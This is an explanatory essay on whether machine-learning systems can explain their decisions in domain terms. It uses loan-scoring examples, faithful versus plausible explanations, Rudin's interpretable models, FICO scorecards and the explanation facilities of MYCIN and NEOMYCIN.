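# Can a learning system explain its decisions in the language of its domain, and does that depend on how it learns?

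## What it means to explain a decision in domain terms

An explanation in domain terms gives the reasons for a decision in the vocabulary of its field, such as late payments and credit ratings in lending, or fever and swollen lymph nodes in medicine. People who make such decisions professionally can usually give one when asked. Computer programs now make or prepare many of the same decisions, often by rules that nobody wrote. In machine learning, a procedure adjusts the program until it fits past cases. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives two reasons why the resulting programs are hard to understand. A deep neural network (a large web of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, or weights) can have millions of parameters that interact nonlinearly. The engineers who chose the learning procedure also mostly do not know why a given parameter has the value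 it does.

People wanted programs to explain themselves before these networks existed. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this wish to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists. With a network, there may be no written rule to point to.

### One refusal, described three ways

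Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by computer. Everyone starts with 100 points, and the cut-off is 70. The computer deducts 20 points for late payments alone and 10 for a short credit history alone, but it deducts 50 for the two together, which is 20 more than the sum of the separate penalties. One applicant has both, so the final score is 50 and the bank refuses the loan.

One true description of this event is arithmetic. Let L be 1 if the applicant has made late payments and 0 if not, and let S be 1 for a short history and 0 for a long one. A small neural network could compute the score with a single intermediate unit, h = max(0, L + S − 1), which stays at zero unless both marks are present:

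score = 100 − 20L − 10S − 20h

For this applicant L, S and h all equal 1, so the score is 100 − 20 − 10 − 20 = 50. An engineer needs this description to repair the network. But without the labels on L and S, nothing in it refers to lending, and the same equation could set the dose of a drug.

A small causal diagram can describe the same event with named variables. Arrows run from "late payments" and "short credit history" to "score", and from "score" to "decision". If the diagram also shows how many points each factor deducted, a reader can work out what would have changed the decision. The applicant would have scored 90 without the late payments, or 80 with a longer credit history, and either score would have led to approval. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) call a model intelligible if a person can predict in this way how a change in one feature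 will change the output.

A lender can also explain a refusal to the applicant in a sentence such as "We refused your application because you have made late payments and your credit history is short." In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, publishes a sample letter for lenders that use points. The letter states that the applicant's score was too low and then lists reasons such as "Insufficient credit experience". Short standard phrases like this are called reason codes.

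### Why one system can have several true descriptions

The three descriptions are compatible. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) made the general point in *The Philosophy and the Approach* with the example of a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level of description states what the machine computes and why. It adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the goods makes no difference and that returning an item cancels its price. The next level describes the method, such as adding Arabic numerals from right to left with carrying. The lowest level describes the physical device, and wires and transistors may carry out the same method as a child with a pencil. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, and that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them.

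The bank could likewise replace its neural network with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, without changing any possible applicant's score. The tree would check for late payments, then the length of the credit history, and assign 100, 90, 80 or 50 points. The equation with its intermediate unit describes only the network, but the causal diagram and the sentence to the applicant are true of both. In Marr's scheme, the equation and the tree belong to the middle level, while the diagram and the sentence describe what the scorer computes and why.

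Zednik applies Marr's levels of analysis to a loan-risk program and shows that different people need explanations at different levels. A clerk must know the format for entering a date of birth, a manager must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, and an engineer must know the program's internal variables. Refused applicants and regulators can mostly do without these details, because they ask about the things in the world that the variables represent, such as income or place of birth. Broniatowski gives a similar example, in which an application to rent a home is refused. The applicant could be told the coefficients of a statistical formula and that the result was below the threshold, or could be told that the problem was a lack of rental history. The applicant can learn what to do next only from the second account. Broniatowski reserves the word "explanation" for the first, which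 describes the mechanism, and calls the second an "interpretation", though he notes that computer scientists often ignore this distinction.

Engineers already described a computer as circuits, as logic and as a program that handles symbols. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) added a more abstract level, at which one lists only an agent's goals, knowledge and available actions, and predicts that it will choose an action it knows will lead to one of its goals. At this level, the bank's system has the goal of repayment and the knowledge that applicants with both marks often default, so it refuses.

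Newell thought that such levels depend on the system's structure, not only on the observer. An electronic circuit can be described as a logic system only if it has the right structure. If he is right, a network's ability to produce loan decisions does not guarantee that its workings can be truly described in terms of late payments, and whether they can has to be investigated. In a footnote, he also set aside the philosophical idea that rationality implies an ability to give reasons. On this view, a system could merit a description in terms of what it knows and wants and still be unable to give that description itself.

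### A second scorer with the same answer

Suppose the bank used a different program that also starts from 100 points and has a cut-off of 70, but ignores payment records. It deducts 50 points from anyone who lives in one particular postcode and nothing from anyone else. Our applicant lives there, scores 50 and gets the same refusal. Home address is a plausible input, since Zednik's loan example lists it next to income and age.

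Suppose also that, in the bank's files, everyone in that postcode has both late payments and a short history, and nobody elsewhere has both. The two programs then make the same decision in every case on file, and their decisions differ only when something about the applicant changes.

| The applicant | Credit-record scorer | Postcode scorer |
|---|---|---|
| as described | 50, refusal | 50, refusal |
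| without the late payments | 90, loan | 50, refusal |
| with a long credit history | 80, loan | 50, refusal |
| at an address in another postcode | 50, refusal | 100, loan |

If the bank sends the same sentence in both cases, it will be true of the credit-record scorer and false of the postcode scorer, but the applicant will find it equally convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the output. They suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. An applicant misled about the postcode scorer could spend years paying every bill on time, apply again and fail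 again. Under the American rules, a lender who ticks the closest factor on the list has not complied if that was not the factor used, according to a note to the sample forms in the copy that CustomsMobile reproduces. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Agreement between decisions is a weak guide to whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much research assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A common measure built on this assumption, fidelity, counts how often a simple explanatory model reproduces the original model's decisions. On the bank's files, the credit-record scorer would have perfect fidelity as an explanation of the postcode scorer, even though every reason drawn from it would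 be false.

Human ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful either, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. They measure plausibility, and according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), so did most evaluations of the explanations that language models give for their own answers. An explanation can even be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached them.

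Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Weld and Bansal argue that a good explanation should be both faithful and easy to understand, and that these aims almost always conflict, because a full trace of a large network is too complex to follow and any simplification leaves something out. Even our one-line sentence about the credit-record scorer omits that either mark alone would have left the applicant above 70. A longer letter could add this, but it could not so easily state how much of the loss each mark caused. The extra 20 points come from the combination, so dividing them between the marks requires a convention such as Shapley values, a method from game theory. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, for a given model and task or for a given range of inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding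 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats it as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and their indirect tests can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models.

A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision, by a procedure that took no part in making it, and it may or may not be faithful. If a separate program reads the credit-record scorer's deductions and turns them into a letter, the letter is post-hoc and faithful. The same letter would be post-hoc and unfaithful if it were sent automatically after every refusal by the postcode scorer. Needing no post-hoc explanation is not enough to make a system trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a language network gives some words more weight than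 others. Researchers had treated those weights as explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

### Mechanism, architecture and explanatory layer

Discussions of whether a machine can explain its decisions often fail to distinguish three parts of its design. The low-level learning mechanism consists of the units that make up the system and the procedure that adjusts them, such as an algorithm that grows a decision tree by splitting data or one that tunes the weights of a network. The high-level architecture is the division of the system into interacting parts with different functions. A bank might run its scorer alone, or combine it with a memory of earlier applications and a component that monitors the scorer. The explanatory layer is the component that describes what the system did in domain terms, which in the bank's case is the letter-writing program.

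A system's mechanism, explanatory layer and architecture can vary independently. A decision tree may be readable to an engineer, but it sends the applicant nothing unless it has a component that writes letters, while a neural network with that component sends a fluent paragraph. An elaborate architecture could consist entirely of neural networks or of hand-written rules. Weld and Bansal's survey divides methods into models simple enough to read directly and complex models explained by a simpler model. This division covers the mechanism and the explanatory layer but not the architecture.

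"Can it explain?" also covers four different abilities, and a system may have some without the others.

An explanation in domain terms needs the domain's concepts. The credit-record scorer already has them, because the bank supplies "late payments" as an input. A network that receives a raw list of transactions would have to form some internal equivalent, which may not match the vocabulary of lending. Zednik imagines a loan program whose learned categories roughly resemble traits such as honesty or foolhardiness. This program classes an applicant as foolhardy who looks unremarkable to the bank's staff. Weld and Bansal point out that in image recognition the decisive features may be textures that have no ready name, so an explanation might have to define new terms.

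The system must also use those concepts in the decision. The postcode scorer could contain an accurate variable for late payments that has no effect on the score. Zednik makes the same distinction between research methods. A diagnostic classifier, a second network that researchers train to read information from the first one's internal activity, can show that the information is present. To show that a variable affects the decision, researchers have to switch it on or off and see whether the output changes.

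Whatever writes the explanation also needs access to information about what the decision used. If the credit-record scorer passes on only the word "refusal" and keeps no record of its deductions, a letter-writer with only that word and the application form can only make a guess, perhaps a good one, at the reasons for the refusal.

The last part of explaining a decision is putting the reasons into words that suit the reader. A stored log of deductions gives access to the reasons but does not put them into such words. Suitable wording without access to the reasons is more troublesome. Jacovi and Goldberg describe text generators trained on explanations that people wrote, whose output is likely to convince readers but is not guaranteed to be faithful to the system's reasoning.

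### Four views

People disagree about what gives a machine these abilities. One view is that they depend on the low-level learning mechanism. In Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a bank accused of discrimination, an auditor could understand a decision tree but hardly a neural network. Others, including the philosopher Aaron Sloman, emphasize the high-level architecture. They hold that a system can explain itself, whatever it is built from, if it has the right parts in the right relations, including parts that monitor its own workings. A third view is that engineers can add an explanatory layer to any finished system without changing how it decides. Finally, some expect that a network can learn to explain itself by training on explanations, much as it learned to decide by training on cases.

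## The view that the learning method decides

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because it withholds applicants' race from the algorithm. Yet its approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a trial with ten genuine applicants whom human judges considered equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

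They argue that whether anyone can find out why the program judges applicants by race depends on how it learned. If it is a complicated neural network, or the product of a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate solutions at random and keeps those that perform best, it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, it does so. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable), an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in very poor areas. Both kinds of model have a separate, labeled place for each variable, so the auditor can look for "previous address" and see how the model uses it. In an ordinary neural network, the address mixes with the other inputs in the first layer of units and again in every later layer.

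The auditor still has to know which districts are poor and who lives there, but the tree at least shows where to look. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this matters because a program that takes over a social task also takes on its social requirements. They write that it would be deeply frustrating if every bank refused a seemingly excellent application and nobody could find out why, even in principle.

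Luke Muehlhauser found much the same contrast in the writings of safety engineers, and summarized it as a "common view" in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but a system that people can inspect allows further checks, including mathematical proofs that it meets a specification. Logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect because each statement has a precise meaning, whereas the weights of a neural network mean little to an observer. Muehlhauser allowed for exceptions, such as early methods for extracting rules from networks. The common view also holds that the methods that predict best tend to be the hardest to interpret. If so, a bank that wants reasons for its lending decisions must accept more bad loans.

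### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that the choice of model matters, but in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) she calls it a "myth" that readable models must predict worse. She makes this claim chiefly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. She also argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because if it matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. A model built to be interpretable avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the decision.

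One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS learned from Florida data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else the prediction is no arrest. On data from Broward County, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives. CORELS finds such short lists by minimizing

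share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The comparison is weaker evidence against black boxes than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. But Rudin also says that standard machine-learning methods do about equally well at predicting reoffending.

Rudin argues that such simple models can match complex ones because a finite dataset rarely determines a single best model. Many different models come close to the best accuracy, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can read. This is a reason to search for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given dataset.

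Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organizations to report how well interpretable models did on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a version of the stronger rule in which deployers must show that no interpretable model performs as well, and concludes that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make high-stakes decisions.

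### How a readable credit model works

Lenders had readable models long before machine learning. A points scorecard assigns a fixed number of points to each answer or range of values, and the total determines the estimated risk. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces widely used American credit scores, groups its data into five categories. Payment history counts for 35 percent of the score, amounts owed for 30, length of credit history for 15, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 each.

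In 2018 FICO published data on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines and challenged researchers to predict defaults and explain the predictions. Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin, submitted a model that people could read directly, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). Its simplest part is a learned scorecard for a single input, the "external risk estimate", for which higher values are better. Points on the scorecard count toward the risk of default.

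| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| 81 or more | −1.094 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 71–75 | +0.269 |
| 64–70 | +1.017 |
| 63 or less | +1.799 |

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows where these numbers come from. The learning program assigns 0.782 points for an estimate below 64, 0.748 for one below 71, 0.595 for one below 76, 0.768 for one below 81, and −1.094 for having an estimate at all. An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all five conditions and receives the sum, 1.799. The program is not allowed to assign negative points to the four thresholds, so a better estimate can never increase the predicted risk.

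The full model has 23 inputs, which the researchers divided into ten groups, or subscales, according to their meaning. For example, three measures of the length of an applicant's credit history form a subscale called "Trade Open Time". The model then calculates risk in two layers:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + points for the inputs in subscale k)

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Each rₖ is a risk of default estimated from one subscale alone, and r is the final risk. Training sets the constants b and bₖ and the weights αₖ, and no αₖ may be negative.

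The program explains a prediction by picking the two subscales with the largest contributions αₖrₖ, then the two largest factors within each. The applicant in the researchers' demonstration has a predicted default risk of 95.2 percent, and the two largest contributions are from Delinquency (1.973) and Trade Open Time (1.947). The factors include a poor payment record in the past 12 months and an average of 48 months or less on file. These roughly match the late payments and short credit history of our refused applicant, and the program takes them directly from the sums that produced the prediction.

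The output would still need work before it could serve as a letter. One factor reads "MaxDelq2PublicRecLast12M is 6 or less", which only a reader with the data dictionary can understand. Another is an average of 69 months or less on file, which is redundant because the list already includes 48 months or less.

Chen and colleagues compared the model with several others by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing would score 0.5. They ran the other models twice, once on the original inputs and once on inputs divided into ranges like those in the scorecard.

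| Model | AUC, inputs in ranges | AUC, original inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.806 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost (many small trees, each correcting the last) | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Single decision tree | 0.771 | 0.757 |

The interpretable model was no less accurate here, at 73.8 percent against 73.2 percent for XGBoost on the same ranges. But preparing the inputs mattered more than choosing among the top four models, and it raised the neural network's AUC by 0.05. The single decision tree, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave as an example of a transparent model, did clearly worse.

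### A neural network that gives reasons

Chen and colleagues point out that the two-layer model has the form of a small neural network. Its subscales are hidden units, and the researchers note that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, can fine-tune it. Unlike an ordinary network, it is constrained so that each input feeds only one hidden unit, each hidden unit has a meaning in lending, and certain inputs can affect the result in only one direction. How tightly a model is constrained therefore seems to matter more than the learning method, and engineers can constrain a network as well as a tree.

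FICO has developed its own way to do this, described in *Deep Dive*, a post on the company's website. It aims for a network in which each hidden unit depends on very few inputs, for example two. FICO trains the network to minimize prediction error plus a penalty based on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes small weights to zero and so removes connections. If a unit still has too many inputs, engineers train another network, with the same penalty, to reproduce that unit's output. They repeat this until every unit is within the limit. The result can be a deep network in which some units combine other units rather than facts about the applicant, so limiting connections is not enough to ensure that every unit has a name a borrower would recognize.

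People supply the names. In the FICO presentation *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, Nalborski (2025) describes a hidden unit with two inputs: the number of collections (debts passed to a collector) of $500 or more, and the age of the applicant's credit. Each input can be in one of three states, roughly low, typical or high, so the unit has 3² = 9 combinations. Analysts write a reason for each combination in advance, such as "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age". If the two inputs pull in opposite directions, the analysts name the stronger one and add that the other offset it. A unit with six inputs would need 3⁶ = 729 reasons, which Nalborski considers more than anyone could write.

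The intermediate unit in our credit-record scorer, h = max(0, L + S − 1), would fit this scheme. It has two inputs, and when it is active, its reason would be "late payments combined with a short credit history".

FICO also trains the network to rely on a few strong units, because lenders usually give no more than three or four reasons. To explain a score, the program ranks the hidden units by the absolute size of their contributions and looks up the reasons for the top few. In Nalborski's example, the six contributions are 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1, and the program selects −3.2, 2.3 and 1.2. The first of these moved the score in the opposite direction from the other two. A refusal letter based on this list would have to leave out whatever had helped the applicant. Both accounts show how a network can supply reasons, but FICO gives no accuracy figures for these networks in either,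 so they don't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost.

### What readability costs

Newer comparisons of accuracy have mixed results. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3, a large network trained in advance on a vast number of tables, many of them synthetic, performed best. It takes a lender's past cases and a new application as input and makes a prediction without changing its weights. Its average AUC was 0.764, against 0.750 for the best conventional method, a boosted-tree method called CatBoost.

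Logistic regression, the formula behind many scorecards, trailed by more. It scored 0.716, against 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3, in a side experiment on six of the datasets with a default rate of 15 percent. Ensembles, which combine many models, also did better in an older benchmark of 41 methods, consistently gaining three to five AUC points, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

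These results count against plain logistic regression more than against Rudin's view. Baesens and colleagues included no modern additive model of the kind she recommends, and they did not divide the inputs into ranges, a step that had raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.03 on FICO's data. In datasets with more than 99 inputs, they also merged the inputs into at most 99 combinations. This is reasonable for comparing accuracy, but a combination of income, age and debt has no name that a lender could put in a letter.

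The opaque models had weaknesses too. When the researchers removed defaults until they made up only 0.25 percent of cases, logistic regression overtook CatBoost, scoring 0.689 against 0.683, though TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) included a modern additive model, an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and can add terms for pairs. It scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a model of the same type as TabPFN-3. These differences were well within the margin of 0.005 that the researchers had set beforehand. The additive model made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Interpretable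 neural networks can come close too. *XNNTab* (2025) presents one for tables that beat other interpretable models on nearly all its test sets and fell slightly short of XGBoost on one of them.

For tables with named columns, then, the trade-off looks small and may often be zero, provided the readable model is a good one. Finding a good one takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable models on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking, so a lender would have to try several. Models that search for the simplest structure also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work because she thinks a flawed decision about someone's life is worse than the loss of analysts' time. She also thinks readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms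 performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed dataset, but the team made large gains by reading the models, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

### Size and names

Even if Rudin is right about accuracy, the learning method may not be what makes a model readable. XGBoost is built from decision trees, yet Chen and colleagues class boosted trees among the models too complex to visualize. Even a single tree has more than a million endpoints if it covers every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. Muehlhauser raised this difficulty himself. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether the same holds with 100,000 of each. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something, which the rules may not allow.

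Defenders can answer that controlling a model's size should be part of the learning method. CORELS penalizes every rule in a model, and Rudin criticizes older tree algorithms for using perhaps 200 conditions where five would do. She also notes that a large logical model can give a short explanation of each case. With the million-endpoint tree, an applicant would need to see only 20 answers. That might satisfy the applicant, but an auditor who suspects discrimination needs to know how the tree treats other applicants.

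The blogger Bayesian Investor argued in 2017 that a trained network is hard to understand mostly because the information in it is complex, as with the tax code. An engineer can write out the network's decision as a formula, but the formula may have a thousand terms. If the complexity is in the subject, a decision tree that captured all of it would be no easier to read. Rudin would reply that much of the complexity is unnecessary, because a simpler model often predicts as well. The question has to be settled separately for each data set, and for credit records the evidence so far mostly favors Rudin.

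But a small model may also fail to explain its decisions. Muehlhauser observed in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept isn't necessarily clearer than a large neural network. The same is true of a short list of rules about "variable 14". Readable credit models depend on people having already given the inputs meaningful names. Chen and colleagues note that each of the 23 inputs in FICO's data is itself interpretable, so the algorithm doesn't have to construct a representation. But one of those inputs, the external risk estimate, combines other markers of risk and is the only input in its subscale. An applicant who learns that this estimate was too low has learned little more than that another score was bad.

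Photographs and raw text have no such names. A rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be short and faithful but useless to a radiologist. Lenders face the same difficulty as they add text and networks of borrowers to their data, the areas where Baesens and colleagues see the strengths of deep learning in credit.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model whose predictions can be explained without naming concepts. Each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and anyone can inspect the weights. On 55 datasets, the model came within 0.2 percent of TabICL's accuracy. A bank could use it to show which earlier borrowers counted most against an applicant, but someone would still have to say what those borrowers had in common with her.

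Rudin's answer for images also relies on examples. She describes networks with a "prototype layer", which learns typical parts of training images, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to decide on a species. So far, she reports, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though harder to train. The explanation is faithful because it shows the similarities the network used to decide. But it consists of image patches, and the viewer has to name what they show. In one example, the network compares a bird with four prototypes of a clay-colored sparrow, and Rudin writes in the caption only that the first "seems to be comparing the bird's head".

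## The view that the high-level architecture decides

If an auditor could examine every neuron in a loan officer's brain, she would find no labeled place for late payments. The brain would be at least as hard to read as an artificial network, yet the officer can tell an applicant that she refused the loan because of late payments and a short credit history. People who believe that architecture matters more than the learning method can argue from this fact in four steps:

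1. Loan officers can explain their decisions in the terms of lending.
2. Networks of neurons produce both the decisions and the explanations.
3. So a system can consist of neurons and still explain its decisions.
4. What allows it to do so must therefore be the organization of those neurons.

The third step does not contradict Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were asking whether an auditor could read a network from the outside. An auditor could not read the officer's brain that way either, but her employer can usually ask her for her reasons. The fourth step is a larger claim and needs separate support.

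### Sloman's conjecture

In *The mind as a control system*, Sloman (1993) offered a general version of the fourth step, the conjecture that "architecture dominates mechanism". On this view, what a mind can do depends mainly on which parts it has, what each does and how they affect one another, and less on what they are made of. Sloman thought the difference between neural networks and symbolic programs was relatively minor.

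He describes the architecture of a mind as a virtual machine, a computing term for a system that exists in software and runs on a physical machine. A spreadsheet, for example, has cells and formulas whichever chip the computer uses. An engineer who examined the transistors would see nothing that looked like a cell, but the total could still have changed because someone edited cell B4. If minds are like this, "she refused because of the late payments" can be a true causal explanation even though no single neuron stands for late payments.

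Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes a human-like architecture with three kinds of component that run at the same time. Reactive components respond directly to what they detect. Deliberative components consider possible actions before the system takes one. Meta-management components monitor the others and can redirect them. In a bank's system, a reactive component might reject any form without a signature, while a deliberative component might predict what would happen if the bank lent a smaller sum. A meta-management component might detect that the deliberative component keeps returning to the applicant's address, and stop it.

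Explanation would depend most on this self-monitoring. Sloman regards some kinds as trivial, such as a program that checks the contents of a register, a small storage slot in a processor. In a richer kind, subsystems run alongside the rest of the system and produce lasting, high-level descriptions of its activity that serve many purposes. A refusal letter could use a description such as "the late payments lowered the score", but a list of active units would not help the applicant.

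Sloman also treats introspection as a form of perception, so it can go wrong. He writes that a voltmeter cannot be mistaken about what voltage it reports, but that the report can differ from the actual voltage. Similarly, a monitoring component could register late payments as the reason for a decision that the system had based on the postcode.

Sloman was writing about minds in general, so applying his conjecture to explanations of loan decisions is an inference. One research project, described in the undated *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, came close to making that inference. It concerns programs that choose their actions by consulting beliefs and goals. Because people also explain their actions by citing beliefs and goals, the project's question is whether such programs could explain themselves in the same way.

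### Rules that MYCIN could recite but not justify

If architecture matters more than mechanism, a system built entirely from readable parts could still explain itself badly. Expert systems can help test this, because people wrote their rules in the terms of the domain. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that such a system "need not be a psychological model". It could explain itself by displaying its rules.

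Clancey (1983) gives an example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. MYCIN asks a physician whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defenses against infection. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. After a second WHY, it replies that this bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third WHY brings up rule 543, which applies to patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids and for whom there is only circumstantial evidence about the cause. The rule assigns E. coli a certainty of 0.4, on a scale where 1 is definite, and assigns lower values to two other bacteria.

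These answers are faithful, since they come from the rules that MYCIN is applying. But the program treats every WHY as a question about which rule needs the information, and it cannot tell a physician why the rule is correct.

Clancey's main example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." When he joined the project in 1975, he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was right, as Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. The missing reasoning is a short chain:

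tetracycline in a young child → deposits of the drug in growing bones → discolored teeth → an undesirable change to the body → don't prescribe it

MYCIN contains only the two ends of this chain. It can report that it ruled out tetracycline because the patient is six, but it has no information about bones or teeth. A physician who knows the whole chain can also tell when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and discolored teeth are the lesser harm.

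Some of MYCIN's behavior had no medical reason. When several rules could help with a goal, the program tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) only because of their numbers. In other cases a reason existed, but only the person who wrote the rule knew it. The alcoholism rule first checked that the patient was over 17 because its writer assumed that children are not alcoholics, but that assumption was not recorded anywhere in MYCIN.

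Clancey found that the physicians, too, very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been using them. He thinks experts skip these steps in the reasoning because they stay the same from one patient to the next.

This gap would be harmless in many refusal letters. If a lender's rule rejects anyone with less than a year of credit history, the letter can cite the short history. But an applicant who asks why a short history matters needs the missing reasoning, such as that the lender has too little evidence of how she handles debt. Because its rules were readable, MYCIN could give reasons for its decisions, but it could not justify the rules themselves. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, reviewed such systems and concluded that even the reasons they gave, which were edited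 traces of the program's inferences, helped people debug the program but were of limited value to most users.

### What NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN added

Clancey later helped to reorganize MYCIN's knowledge so that a teaching program could use it. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* presents the new system as a psychological model of diagnosis, which the MYCIN team had thought unnecessary. NEOMYCIN separates the strategy of diagnosis from the medical facts. One strategic rule, "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", mentions no disease. The medical knowledge labels certain bacteria as unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. When that disease is one of its hypotheses, the program looks up the label, adds those bacteria to the list and investigates each in turn. A low white-cell count would be relevant to some of them, but NEOMYCIN first asks more broadly whether the patient is a compromised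 host, as an efficient physician would.

NEOMYCIN can explain its strategy because the strategy has its own rules. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, by Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, shows how the program can describe its plan for the current patient and also state a general principle, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. In MYCIN, that principle was at best implicit in the order of the rules.

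An explicit strategy still does not explain why tetracycline is bad for children. Clancey describes a separate demonstration program for explaining causes of this kind. It restates the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. The program explains the alcoholism rule by stating that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defenses. Readers must already know that the organism then travels in the blood to the membranes around the brain.

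This story helps a student understand the rule, but MYCIN didn't use it to make a diagnosis. Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that the program would reason through the story, but he saw that physicians can't observe many of the steps and that experts mostly go straight from symptoms to conclusions. They use the causal story afterwards to check that everything fits. The knowledge that justifies a decision may therefore differ from the knowledge that produces it, in people as well as in programs.

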